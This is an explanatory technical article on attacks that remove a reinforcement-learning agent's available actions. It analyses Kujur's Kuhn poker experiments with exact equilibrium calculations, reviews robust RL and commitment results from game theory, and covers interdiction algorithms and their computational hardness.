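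An optimal policy would have to get at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from state 2. To get 100 from state 2, it would have to take action 1 every time, whatever it saw. But an agent that always takes action 1 never leaves state 1, where it earns nothing. So no policy is best everywhere, and the agent has to trade one starting state against another. (If it knows where it will start, it can still find the best policy for that start.)

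The theorem covers policies that use only the current observation, but memory can help. Venkatesh and colleagues studied a defense in which the agent tracks every state consistent with what it has seen and done, and picks the action with the best worst-case value across them. Most of the protection came from using this rule when the agent acted rather than from building it into training. In one grid world, the rule made the agent too cautious when there was no attacker.

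Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that the difficulty is rare. They proved that if false observations never change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack. The corridor meets this condition. They argue that nearly all states in complex tasks also meet it when the changes are small enough. On this view, trained agents are fragile because their value estimates, though accurate on average, can be badly wrong at particular points.

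Finding the robust policy remains a practical problem. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments on a simulated walking robot called Ant. With ordinary training, its return was 5,381 with true observations and −3,107 under the most damaging of six attacks. With training against the strongest adversary, the returns were 1,709 and 1,648. The attacks barely reduced the second agent's return, but even without an attack it earned less than a third of what the first agent did.

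Visible removal avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose an attacker picks which actions to remove each time the victim reaches a state, under fixed limits for each state, and the victim sees the shortened list before it chooses. Both sides then know everything relevant when they move, as in chess. Dynamic programming gives each state a definite value, and a single policy, which takes the best remaining action, is optimal from every state.

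In the three-state example, an attacker who can remove an action only in state 1 removes action 2. The victim then gets 0 from state 1 and 100 from the other states, and no other policy could do better from any state. If the attacker can remove an action in every state, the victim gets 0 from all of them, even though it is still playing optimally. An optimal policy always exists against visible removal, but it may earn little reward.

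This depends on the victim knowing what the attacker can do next. If the attacker has a limited number of removals per episode and the victim can't tell how many are left, part of the state is again hidden.

### Is removal more severe than replacement?

Kujur calls the set of available actions a "more severe attack surface" than the targets of earlier attacks, and compares removal with replacement in Kuhn poker. One attacker learned which actions to remove, and another learned when to replace the victim's choice. Both used REINFORCE, with 20 updates and 500 hands of victim training for each. Over 10 runs, the victim averaged −0.02 per hand with no attack, −0.24 with learned replacement and −1.01 with learned removal. The uncertainty is about ±0.09 for each attack, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

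Kujur's explanation is that replacement only adds noise and preserves the victim's ability to choose, while removal takes the decision away. This is true of a takeover that happens 10% of the time. It isn't true of replacement in general, as an argument in five steps shows:

1. In Kuhn poker the victim always has two options. If the attacker removes "bet", the table receives "pass".
2. An attacker who can replace any chosen action can turn every "bet" into "pass" and let every "pass" through. The table again receives "pass" every time.
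3. The cards, the opponent and the payoffs depend only on what the table receives, so the two attacks have the same effect on the hand.
4. The same substitution works in each of the six information states. For every mask, there is a replacement rule that does the same damage.
5. The most harmful replacement rule is therefore at least as harmful as the most harmful mask, and the fourfold gap can't come from the power of the attack class alone.

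The victim is still learning, which could be an objection to the third step, but learning can't explain much here because the removal victim seems to have had no free decisions left. Its −1.01 is close to the −0.98 that Kujur reports for masking all six states, and a victim whose every move is forced plays the same way whatever it has learned. Learning could matter more if only some states were masked. Under replacement, the victim tries "bet", gets the result of a pass and records that as the value of betting. Under removal, the value of "bet" may stay at its old level and mislead the victim about earlier decisions, which could make removal more harmful than replacement.

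The details of the replacement rule are a more likely explanation. Kujur writes that the attacker observes the information state and replaces the chosen action with "another legal action (or no-op)". In Kuhn poker the only other legal action is the opposite one. Kujur doesn't specify whether the attacker considers the victim's choice when deciding whether to replace it.

If it doesn't, it can only decide how often to reverse the victim's moves in each information state. Reversing them every time is a weak attack on a victim that keeps learning, because the victim finds out that "bet" now passes and adjusts. Reversing them half the time is stronger, because every decision becomes a coin flip whatever the victim chooses.

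No rule in this family can make a victim that re-plans well lose more than it would by flipping a coin at every decision, because an even choice between two options stays even however often the attacker reverses it. Against an opponent that responds perfectly, a first player who flips a coin at every decision loses an average of 1/3 after an opening bet and 1/2 after an opening pass, or 5/12 (about 0.42) overall. Under the mask that Kujur's removal attacker learned, the victim loses 7/6, or about 1.17, against such an opponent. A replacement attacker that ignored the victim's choice would therefore have been much weaker than the removal attacker however well it trained, and the measured −0.24 is within the range it could reach.

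If the attacker did take the choice into account, it may have been able to match the mask but failed to learn how. One reason to expect this is that it would have had twelve cases to learn, two for each information state, from the same 20 updates. The removal attacker also started with an advantage. It forces a move wherever it removes an action, and removing actions at random in all six states already brings the victim down to −0.92, so most of the damage required no skill in choosing targets.

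A simple experiment to distinguish these explanations would be to run the learned mask as a replacement rule, which replaces the victim's action only when the mask would have removed it. By the argument above, the victim should do about as badly as it did under removal. If it does, the original gap reflects how Kujur built and trained the replacement attacker.

Removal can still be the more serious threat in practice if it is easier to carry out or harder to notice. Both conditions depend on the particular system, and the experiment doesn't test them.

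### When the list itself is false

Removal and falsified observation overlap when the victim learns its options from a message that the attacker can edit. In Kujur's poker experiments, for example, the victim's input includes a shortened list of moves, which omits one that the rules still allow.

Perfect perception would prevent the harm only if the victim could submit an action that had been removed from its list. A poker program that knew the rules would realize that "fold" was missing, since a player facing a bet can always fold. If it could send "fold" anyway and the table accepted it, the attack would fail, so this would be an attack on perception. Kujur's victims would also recognize the attack if they knew the rules, but they would still have to choose from the list.

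A shortened list of actions can also mislead the victim about the rest of its situation. Many poker games cap the number of raises in a round, so a missing "raise" normally means the players have reached the cap. A victim whose network takes the list as input may have learned this connection. If an attacker removes "raise" early in the round, the victim loses the option and may also misjudge how the betting has gone, even though its record of the betting is accurate.

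An attacker can also add options to the list. If "check" appears when it isn't legal, the victim may choose it and waste its turn or trigger some default action. This is purely an observation attack because the available set hasn't changed, although it alters the same list as a removal and would need the same access to the software.

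## What a removal costs, worked out in a small poker game

Kuhn poker is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much the victim loses from each removal. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player passes or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second player folds or calls. If the first player passes, the second player can also pass, or can bet, and then the first player folds or calls. A player who folds loses one chip. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins one chip if nobody bet, or two if a player called a bet. The victim is always the first player, as in Kujur's experiments.

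Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* gives every equilibrium of this game. The second player has only one equilibrium policy, while the first player has one for each value of a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. The table gives the probability of each move.

| Card | First player opens with a bet | First player calls a bet | Second player bets after a pass | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
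| Jack | $\alpha$ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | $\alpha + 1/3$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | $3\alpha$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack so that an opponent holding the queen does equally well by calling or folding. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against the jack, which is 3 better than folding, and loses 2 against the king, which is 1 worse. One call against the jack therefore offsets three against the king. If bluffs with the jack made up a larger share of the bets, the opponent would always call, and if they made up a smaller share, it would always fold.

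With every member of the family, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. There are six equally likely deals, two for each card the first player can hold. On average, the first player loses a total of 2 chips over the two deals with the jack, loses 2/3 of a chip over the two with the queen, and wins 7/3 chips over the two with the king. That is a loss of 1/3 of a chip over six deals, or 1/18 per hand. Kuhn thought the first player's disadvantage probably came from having to take the initiative.

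### The twelve single removals

An attacker can remove a single action in twelve ways, two for each of the victim's six information states. The values below are calculated from the rules and don't appear in Kuhn's paper or Kujur's. Each is the equilibrium value of the game with one action removed, when both players know about the mask and adapt their policies to it.

Seven of the twelve removals cost nothing, because some member of the equilibrium family never uses the missing action:

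- The jack must pass at the opening, or the king must. The victim uses the policy with $\alpha = 0$, which never opens with a bet.
- The king must bet at the opening. The victim uses $\alpha = 1/3$, which always does.
- The queen must pass at the opening, the jack must fold to a bet, or the king must call one. Every member of the family already does these things.
- The king must fold to a bet. The victim again uses $\alpha = 1/3$. It always opens with a bet when it has the king, so it never has to answer one.

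The other five do cost something.

| Forced move | Value | Cost | Victim's best adjustment | Opponent's best adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack must bet | −5/18 | 2/9 | Open with a bet on every king, and call with the queen 2/3 of the time | Call every bet with the queen |
| Jack must call | −4/18 | 1/6 | Never open with a bet, and call with the queen 1/3 of the time | Bet the queen after a pass, and call every bet with it |
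| Queen must bet | −1/9 | 1/18 | Open with a bet on every king and a third of jacks | Stop bluffing with the jack |
| Queen must call | −1/9 | 1/18 | Open with a bet on every king and a third of jacks | Stop bluffing with the jack |
| Queen must fold | −1/12 | 1/36 | Open with a bet on half of queens, never on a jack or king | Bluff with the jack half the time |

We can check each value by finding a victim policy that guarantees at least that much and an opponent policy that prevents the victim from getting more. For "jack must bet", the removal that hurts the victim most, the opponent can call every bet with a queen or king, fold the jack, and after a pass bet every king and a third of its jacks. The victim's jack then loses 2 in both of its deals, for −4. Its king does best by betting, which wins 1 from the opponent's jack and 2 from the opponent's queen, for 3. Its queen does best by passing,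 and loses 2/3 as usual. The victim therefore gets at most −5/3 over the six deals, or −5/18 per hand.

In the other half of the check, the victim follows the adjustment in the table. With a queen, the opponent loses 1 more chip by calling a king but wins 3 more by calling a jack, so it should always call. The victim calls with a queen just often enough that the opponent, holding a jack, does equally well whether or not it bluffs after a pass. The total is again −5/3, and the opponent can't lower it.

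A player can normally bluff with the jack because an opponent holding the queen can't tell whether the bet comes from a jack or a king. If the player always bets the jack, bluffs become as common as strong bets, so the opponent should always call with the queen. Being forced to bluff every time is therefore much worse than being forbidden to bluff, which doesn't reduce the player's expected winnings.

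In the "queen must fold" case, the victim can avoid most of the loss by changing its play at another decision. In the full game, opening with a bet on the queen is a mistake, since a jack folds and a king calls. But under the mask, a victim that passes with a queen must fold to any bet, which makes it easy to bluff. If the victim still never opened with a bet on the queen, the game would be worth −1/6 to it. Betting with half its queens raises that to −1/12 and reduces the loss caused by the mask from 1/9 to 1/36.

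### Who gets to re-plan

All of these values assume that both players re-plan. A trained agent may be unable to, or its opponent may not notice the mask. For "jack must call", the loss depends on who adapts:

| | Opponent keeps its equilibrium policy | Opponent re-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Victim keeps its old policy elsewhere | $(1-\alpha)/6$, between 1/9 and 1/6 | $(1+\alpha)/6$, between 1/6 and 2/9 |
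| Victim re-plans | 0 | 1/6 |

If neither side re-plans, the victim loses one extra chip whenever it passes with the jack and the opponent has the king. It holds the jack against the king in one deal in six, and passes with probability $1-\alpha$. Its average extra loss is therefore $(1-\alpha)/6$ chips per deal, which is at most 1/6 and depends on which equilibrium policy the victim learned. For example, *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, uses the policy with $\alpha = 1/3$ as its reference opponent, and that policy would lose an extra 1/9 of a chip per deal.

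If only the victim re-plans, it can recover the whole loss by always opening with a bet when it has the jack. The opponent still folds a queen two times in three, so the bluff averages 0 against the queen and −2 against the king. Passing and then folding, which the victim can no longer do, would have lost 1 against each. Both approaches total −2 across the two cards, so the mask does not reduce the victim's expected payoff.

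This escape fails against an opponent that can also re-plan. Once the opponent learns that the victim always bets with the jack, it always calls with the queen, which puts the victim in the same position as under "jack must bet", with a loss of 2/9. The victim does better never to open with a bet, which limits the loss to 1/6.

The remaining case, where the opponent adapts and the victim doesn't, is the worst for the victim. The opponent starts betting with the queen after a pass, because the victim now loses 2 chips with a jack instead of 1. The victim also wins an extra chip from these bets with a king, but unless $\alpha$ is 0, the victim passes less often with a king than with a jack, so the opponent gains on balance. One removal can cost the victim anywhere from 0 to 2/9. Experiments with a fixed opponent therefore measure a different loss from experiments where both sides learn.

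### Reach probability times value gap

Kujur estimates the damage from masking an information state $h$ by multiplying two quantities:

$$\text{damage} \approx \rho(h)\,\delta(h), \qquad \delta(h) = |Q(h, a^*) - Q(h, a_{\text{forced}})|$$

Here $\rho(h)$ is the reach probability, or how often play arrives at $h$. The value gap $\delta(h)$ is the difference in action value between the best action $a^*$ and the one the mask leaves. A forced mistake matters more if it is worse and if it comes up more often.

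For "jack must call" with $\alpha = 0$, the victim holds the jack and faces a bet in one hand in six. Folding is worth −1 and calling −2, so the gap is 1 and the estimate is 1/6, which is exactly the loss when neither side re-plans.

The match follows from a standard result called the performance difference lemma. A version in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, expresses the gap between any two policies as a sum over states. Applied to a mask that forces moves, it becomes

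$$V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\mathcal{M}}) = \sum_{h \text{ masked}} \rho_{\mathcal{M}}(h)\left[V^{\pi}(h) - Q^{\pi}(h, a_{\text{forced}})\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the same policy with the forced moves, and $V^\pi(h)$ is the old policy's value at $h$. The values on the right come from play without the mask, while the reach probability $\rho_{\mathcal{M}}$ comes from play with it. When the attacker masks only one state, the two reach probabilities are equal, because the forced move can only affect what happens afterwards and a hand never returns to the same state. If the old policy also chose a best action there, Kujur's product is exact.

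This requires the opponent and the rest of the victim's policy to stay as they were. Here are the estimates at equilibrium next to the true costs when both sides re-plan:

| Forced move | Reach × gap | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jack must bet | 0 | 2/9 |
| Jack must call | 1/9 to 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Queen must bet | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Queen must call | 0 | 1/18 |
| Queen must fold | 0 | 1/36 |
| King must fold | 0 to 1/6 | 0 |

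(The other six are 0 in both columns. The ranges depend on $\alpha$.)

The estimated loss from the most damaging removal is zero, because in equilibrium a player holding the jack averages −1 per hand whether they pass or bet. A player randomizes between two actions in equilibrium only if they are equally good, so the value gap is zero at every decision where the player has to be unpredictable. The gap measures what the victim loses by taking one action instead of another against the current opponent, but not what the victim loses when the opponent knows which action is coming.

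For "King must fold", the estimate is instead too high. With $\alpha = 0$, the victim always passes with the king and then faces a bluff in one hand in eighteen. Calling wins 2 and folding loses 1, a gap of 3, so the estimate is $3 \times 1/18 = 1/6$. The true cost is zero because a victim that re-plans bets the king at the opening and never has to choose between calling and folding with it.

Kujur's victims are not at equilibrium and estimate their action values from experience, so they can show a gap where an equilibrium player has none. Even so, the states with the largest estimated products in Kujur's Kuhn experiments repeatedly included the jack facing a bet, the queen at the opening and the king facing a bet. These are the three states where the equilibrium calculation gives a positive product when $\alpha$ is below 1/3. They don't include the jack's opening move, where removing a single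 action does the most damage.

### CAC_w and CAC_v

Kujur also measures how much choice a mask leaves the victim overall. Reach-weighted contingent action capacity, or CAC_w, is

$$\text{CAC}_w(\mathcal{M}) = \sum_h \rho(h)\,\mathbf{1}\big[|\mathcal{M}(h)| > 1\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if at least two actions remain in $h$ and 0 if the move is forced. CAC_w is therefore the average number of real decisions the victim makes per hand, and it is 0 if every move is forced. With no mask, the equilibrium policies in Kuhn poker have a CAC_w between 4/3 and 13/9, because the victim always makes one decision at the opening and makes a second if it passes and the opponent bets.

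CAC_v adds the value gap to each term:

$$\text{CAC}_v(\mathcal{M}) = \sum_h \rho(h)\,\delta(h)\,\mathbf{1}\big[|\mathcal{M}(h)| > 1\big]$$

A decision now counts for more if a wrong choice would lose the player a lot. In the Kuhn experiments, CAC_w and CAC_v both fell along with the victim's reward, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.81 respectively.

CAC_w counts actions without regard to which ones remain. If we hold the reach probabilities fixed, forcing the player to pass with a jack at the opening reduces CAC_w by 1/3, and so does forcing a bet. But the forced pass doesn't lower the player's expected payoff, while the forced bet lowers it by 2/9. CAC_v has a similar problem in a game with two actions, because the gap between them is the same whichever one the attacker removes. Forcing the player to pass with a queen at the opening reduces CAC_v by as much as forcing a bet, even though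 only the bet is a mistake.

CAC_w is even less informative when the victim has more than two actions. Removing one of the three actions in Leduc poker doesn't directly change CAC_w, even if that action was the only good one. An attacker could take away the best action at every decision and leave two bad ones, so Kujur's claim that CAC_w must fall for the victim's play to collapse is hard to defend as a general rule.

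### The two propositions

In Proposition 1, Kujur considers a mask that reduces CAC_w to zero while the players learn by Q-learning in self-play. The victim's policy then converges to the forced moves, the opponent's action values converge to those of a best response, and the pair of policies is stable. Kujur calls this a "deterministic exploitation attractor".

Most of the proposition follows from the definition. A victim with no choices can't change its policy, so the opponent faces an ordinary decision process and can learn to exploit it. But convergence usually also requires the learning rate to shrink over time, which the proposition doesn't state. With a fixed rate, such as the 0.1 in Kujur's experiments, the estimates keep fluctuating with the cards dealt. The opponent can still settle on the right actions if the actions differ enough in value. The proposition doesn't cover masks that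 leave the victim some choices.

In Proposition 2, which covers those partial masks, Kujur states that a victim forced into a single move loses *at least* the reach probability times the value gap. With several masked states, the loss is approximately the sum of these products, and at most the sum computed with the largest possible gap in each state.

If everything else is held fixed and the victim picks the best action, the bound for a single state holds with equality. If the victim re-plans, both bounds can fail. "King must fold" violates the lower bound, since the product can be 1/6 while the cost is 0. "Jack must bet" violates the upper bound, since the largest possible gap is 0 but the cost is 2/9. Re-planning matters because Kujur defines the attacker's goal as minimizing the victim's value after the victim has found its best policy under the mask.

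Kujur acknowledges that the bounds are local and ignore interactions, such as when masking one state changes the values of later ones. But both counterexamples need only one masked state. With the king, the victim avoids the damage by changing an earlier decision, and with the jack, the opponent causes it by changing its own policy. The product is best understood as an estimate of the loss before either player adapts.

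### Several removals at once

Adding up the costs of separate removals can also badly underestimate their combined cost. "King must pass" at the opening costs nothing on its own, because a player with the king can still call if the opponent bets. "King must fold" costs nothing on its own, because the player can bet at the opening instead. If the attacker imposes both, the player has to pass and then fold to any bet, losing a chip every time the opponent bets.

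The opponent should then bet with every card after a pass. The victim loses 1 in each of the two deals where it holds the king, and another 2 in total with the jack, by passing and folding. With the queen it breaks even by calling, since it wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. It therefore loses 4 over the six deals, or 2/3 per hand. The two removals together cost the victim 11/18 per hand, nearly three times as much as the worst single removal, although neither of them costs anything alone.

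The mask that Kujur's attacker learned when it could mask all six states includes this pair:

| Victim's card | Opening move | Answer to a bet | Result over two deals | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Pass | Call | −4 | −2 |
| Queen | Bet | Never faces one | −1 | −2/3 |
| King | Pass | Fold | −2 | 7/3 |

The victim folds its best card and calls with its worst. An opponent that knows this bets after every pass. When the victim bets, the opponent calls with the king and folds the jack. The victim's total over the six possible deals is −7, so it loses 7/6 of a chip per hand on average. About two thirds of the damage comes from the king.

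The mask costs the victim 10/9, or about 1.11, relative to normal play. Taken one at a time, the learned mask's forced moves cost 1/6 for the jack's call, 1/18 for the queen's bet and nothing for the rest, which adds up to only 2/9. Kujur's additive estimate is closer because it also counts the king's fold. Starting from the policy with $\alpha = 0$, it gives 1/6 + 1/18 + 1/6 = 7/18, or about 0.39. This is exactly what the victim would lose against an opponent that kept its equilibrium policy. The remaining 0.72 of the cost comes from the opponent learning to exploit the mask.

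The victim's measured average of −0.98 is slightly better than −7/6 (about −1.17). Random moves by the opponent could account for most of the difference. If the opponent still moved at random 15% of the time when Kujur measured the results, as it did in training, it would choose the wrong one of its two actions in 7.5% of its decisions, and the victim's expected result would be −1.04.

The learned mask is close to the worst possible one but isn't quite there. The worst full mask makes the victim pass with every card, call with the jack, and fold the queen and the king. This gives −8 over the six deals, or −4/3 per hand. No mask can do more damage, as we can see by taking each card in turn:

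- The jack can lose at most 2 in each deal, for −4.
- The king never loses a showdown, so the worst it can do is fold twice, for −2.
- The queen loses 2 in total if it passes and folds. Betting or calling would cost it 2 against the king, but it would win at least 1 from the jack, so it would lose no more than 1 overall.

The learned mask differs from this one only when the player holds the queen. A player forced to bet with the queen loses 1 over the two deals with that card, instead of 2.

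### Can fewer options help?

None of the twelve single removals improves the victim's equilibrium value, and no removal can do so in any two-player zero-sum game. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) set this as an exercise in their lecture notes, *Zero Sum Games*. A player with fewer actions chooses its best guaranteed result from a smaller set, all of which was available before, so the guarantee can only stay the same or get worse.

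This fails when the players' interests are not completely opposed. Rosenberg (2005) gives an example with two actions per player in a worked solution in *A Course in Game Theory*. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the column player does, the row player gets one more point by choosing "bottom". The column player expects this and chooses "right", so both get 2. If the row player can't choose "bottom", the column player can safely choose "left", and both get 3, one point more than when "bottom" was available.

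The gain comes from the other player's response. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) examines many ways that giving up options can strengthen a bargaining position. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy can't hope to frighten it into retreating. Sometimes an outside party removes the option. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, so the pirates had less to gain from threatening people. A secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, which protects them from anyone who would punish them for their choice.

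Commitments like these work only if the other side knows about them. If the column player in Rosenberg's example didn't know that "bottom" was missing, it would still choose "right", and the row player would get 1, less than before. A mask can therefore help its victim in this way only if the opponent knows about it. The commitment also has to be hard to undo. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) adds that both sides may suffer if they make irreversible commitments that conflict.

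Players can also take turns giving up actions. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. It then adds a third action, "painful", that is always worse than defecting. If the row player gives up "defect", its best response to a defector is "painful", and both get 0.5. The column player would therefore rather give up "defect" as well, because both then cooperate and get 3. Without the painful action, the column player would keep "defect" and get 4, so the row player wouldn't give up "defect" in the first place.

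Finding a useful set of actions to give up can be difficult. Deng and Conitzer proved that deciding whether disarmament can lead to a given outcome is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) reaches the same result for disarmament that must make the players better off no matter how they would have played the original game.

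In zero-sum games like poker, commitment gives no such advantage. Schelling points out that an equilibrium player in these games doesn't need to know who its opponent is. Its policy already has the best guarantee available, and any change in the opponent's behavior that helps the opponent hurts the player by the same amount.

Removing options can still help a player that makes mistakes. In Kuhn poker, a first player that flips a coin at every decision averages −1/6 per hand against an opponent that keeps its equilibrium policy. A mask that forces the player to pass at the opening with a queen, fold to a bet with a jack and call a bet with a king improves this to −1/18, the first player's equilibrium value. The player still flips a coin at every other decision, but both options there are equally good against this opponent.

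A learner might benefit in the same way, since it has fewer actions to explore. This may have happened in one of Kujur's experiments, where two agents competed to collect resources on a small grid. Permanently removing the victim's "up" action raised its average result by 0.32. The reward was the difference between what the two agents collected, so the game was zero-sum and the removal can't have improved the victim's equilibrium value. Either the victim learned to play better with three directions than with four, or the opponent, which was also learning, played worse, but Kujur didn't test which.

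## How an attacker would choose what to remove

Kuhn poker has only 729 masks, so an attacker could calculate the damage from each one and pick the worst. This becomes impractical in larger games. In Leduc poker, the victim has about 50 information states, and there are about 10 billion ways to pick ten of them, even before the attacker decides which actions to remove. The form of the budget mainly determines whether there is a shortcut. The problem is easy if a separate limit applies at each visit, and usually hard if the attacker has to divide a total budget among all the states in advance.

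### A limit at each visit

Suppose the attacker may remove up to $m$ actions every time the victim reaches a state, and the victim sees the shortened list before it chooses. The attacker does best by removing the $m$ actions with the highest values, and the victim then takes the best one left. The state is therefore worth its $(m+1)$-th best action value. (If the state has only $m$ actions or fewer, the attacker must leave one, so it leaves the worst.)

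For example, suppose state A has actions worth 10, 9 and 0, and state B has actions worth 12, 1 and 1.

| Removals per visit | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

B is the better state without an attacker. With one removal, the victim loses 1 in A and 11 in B, so A becomes much better. With two removals, B is slightly better again.

The Bellman equation changes in only one place:

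$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\; \underset{a' \in A(s')}{\max\nolimits^{(m+1)}}\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $\max^{(m+1)}$ means the $(m+1)$-th largest value. When $m$ is 0, this is the ordinary equation.

The attacker should remove the actions with the highest values in this equation, which account for later removals. These may not be the actions that were best without an attacker. Suppose the victim is in a third state, C, where it can go to A or to B for no immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without an attacker, going to B is worth 10.8 and going to A is worth 9. With one removal per visit, going to B is worth only 0.9 and going to A is worth 8.1. The attacker should therefore remove the move to A, even though it was the worse option without an attacker, because removing the move to B would leave the victim with 8.1 instead of 0.9.

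The equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is less than 1. To see why, take two sets of action values that differ by at most $D$ for any action:

1. In any state, $m+1$ actions are worth at least $x$ under the first set, where $x$ is the $(m+1)$-th best value. Under the second set, those same actions are worth at least $x - D$, so the $(m+1)$-th best value there is at least $x - D$. The same argument works in reverse, so the two $(m+1)$-th best values differ by at most $D$.
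2. The right-hand side of the equation averages these values over the possible next states and multiplies by $\gamma$. The results for the two sets therefore differ by at most $\gamma D$.
3. If both sets solve the equation, this calculation leaves them unchanged, so their largest difference $D$ can't be more than $\gamma D$. This is only possible if $D$ is 0.

The argument also shows that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the solution. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the largest error falls to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

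Without discounting, the equation can have many solutions. In the three-room corridor with $\gamma = 1$ and one removal per visit, it holds whenever all three rooms have the same value and that value is at most 1. The true value is 0, because the victim never gets out. In a process that always ends, we can avoid this problem by working backwards from the end.

The solution also shows that the attacker gains nothing by varying which actions it removes if the victim plays perfectly. It can use a fixed mask, removing the same $m$ actions every time the victim returns to a given state.

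Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2007), in *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems*, solved the corresponding problem for road networks. A traveler wants the shortest route to a destination, and an attacker can close up to $k$ of the roads leading out of each junction, where $k$ may vary between junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, works outward from the destination and gives each junction the smallest distance it has found along any road. Khachiyan and colleagues modified it to use the $(k+1)$-th smallest distance instead, which takes little more time. The modified algorithm finds a single set of closures that maximizes the distance to the destination from every junction.

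### Blocking games

Some games let players limit each other's options. In the board game Quarto, invented by Blaise Muller, you choose the piece that your opponent must place next. In *Enforce and selective operators of combinatorial games*, Abuku, Kimura and colleagues (2023) trace research on such "Muller twist" games back to the early 2000s.

In ordinary Wythoff Nim, two players take turns removing tokens from two piles. A player can take any number from one pile, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. *Blocking Wythoff Nim* (Larsson, 2010) studies a version in which the opponent can forbid up to $k-1$ moves before each turn, for that turn only.

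A winning option is a move that leaves the opponent in a losing position. A player whose opponent can forbid $k-1$ moves wins only with at least $k$ winning options, since the opponent could otherwise forbid them all. This is the same rule as before with $m = k-1$, because if a winning option is worth 1 and any other option 0, the $k$-th best option is worth 1 exactly when there are at least $k$ winning ones. However, the opponent may forbid every move, in which case the player loses, while a mask has to leave at least one action.

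Suppose the opponent can forbid one move. With piles of 8 and 12, the player's only winning move is to take 5 from each pile, so the opponent forbids it and wins. With piles of 11 and 15, the player can win by taking 3 from each pile or 8 from each, among other moves, so forbidding one move doesn't stop the player from winning.

In the ordinary game, the winning move from piles of 8 and 12 is to take 2 from each, leaving 6 and 10. In the blocking game that move loses, because the opponent then has at least two winning options. As in state C above, the possibility of later removals changes which moves are worth removing now.

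Larsson found all the losing positions for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. For $k = 3$, they are the empty position and every position where one pile has $n$ tokens and the other has $2n+1$ or $2n+2$. *Variants of Wythoff game with terminal positions or blocking maneuvers* (Renard and Rigo, 2025) confirmed both results with an automatic theorem prover. For $k$ from 4 to 20, Larsson offered only conjectures based on computer calculations. We can still determine whether any particular position is losing by working up from the smallest ones.

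An attacker may also have to remove actions in groups. In the games that Abuku and colleagues study, the opponent chooses which of two sets of rules applies to the next move. For example, one set might let a player take tokens from a single pile, while the other requires taking the same number from both. A player facing one empty pile loses, because the opponent can choose the second set, which leaves no legal move. If neither pile is empty, the player can empty one under either set and so wins.

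For a decision process with restrictions of this kind, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{B}(s)} \; \max_{a \in M} Q(s,a)$$

where $\mathcal{B}(s)$ contains the sets of actions that the attacker may leave. The attacker picks the set whose best action is worth least. The proof that there is only one solution works here too.

### A total budget fixed in advance

Now suppose the attacker can remove a total of $k$ actions from anywhere but has to choose them before play starts. The victim then sees the whole mask and re-plans. Researchers call this interdiction. Many of the early applications were military, such as cutting an enemy's supply routes.

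Suppose the victim starts by choosing between states A and B in the earlier example, and the attacker can remove only one action and must do so before the victim chooses. If the attacker removes the best action in B, the victim goes to A and gets 10. If it removes the best action in A, the victim goes to B and gets 12. The attacker therefore can't limit the victim to less than 10. If it could wait until the victim reached A or B, it could limit the victim to 9, because it would always remove an action from the state the victim was in.

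Waiting also makes the calculation easier. If each removal lasts for one visit and the victim knows how many are left, we can add that number to the state and solve a larger version of the same Bellman equation. Ten removals make the number of states only eleven times as large. An attacker that has to commit in advance can't do this, because it must cover routes the victim may never take, and the value of each removal depends on all the others.

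For road networks, Khachiyan and colleagues credit Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber with proving that this problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P = NP. Khachiyan and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor smaller than 2 of the longest distance that $k$ closures could force.

A construction from their proofs shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with some towns joined by streets. Finding the smallest group of towns that includes at least one end of every street is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The construction then adds a highway with one stop for each town, and a free ramp between each town and its stop. The streets are free, but each stretch of highway costs 1. A street between the second and fifth towns lets a traveler skip three stretches of highway.

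To force the traveler to take the whole highway, the attacker has to close the town on at least one end of every street. Finding the fewest towns to close therefore means solving the vertex cover problem. A similar construction works for closing roads instead of towns.

A road network is a decision process without randomness, so choosing the best removals in general decision processes is at least as hard as choosing them in road networks. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) still starts from the hardness result for road networks. If $k$ is small and fixed, the attacker can try every combination of $k$ removals in polynomial time, but the work grows quickly with $k$.

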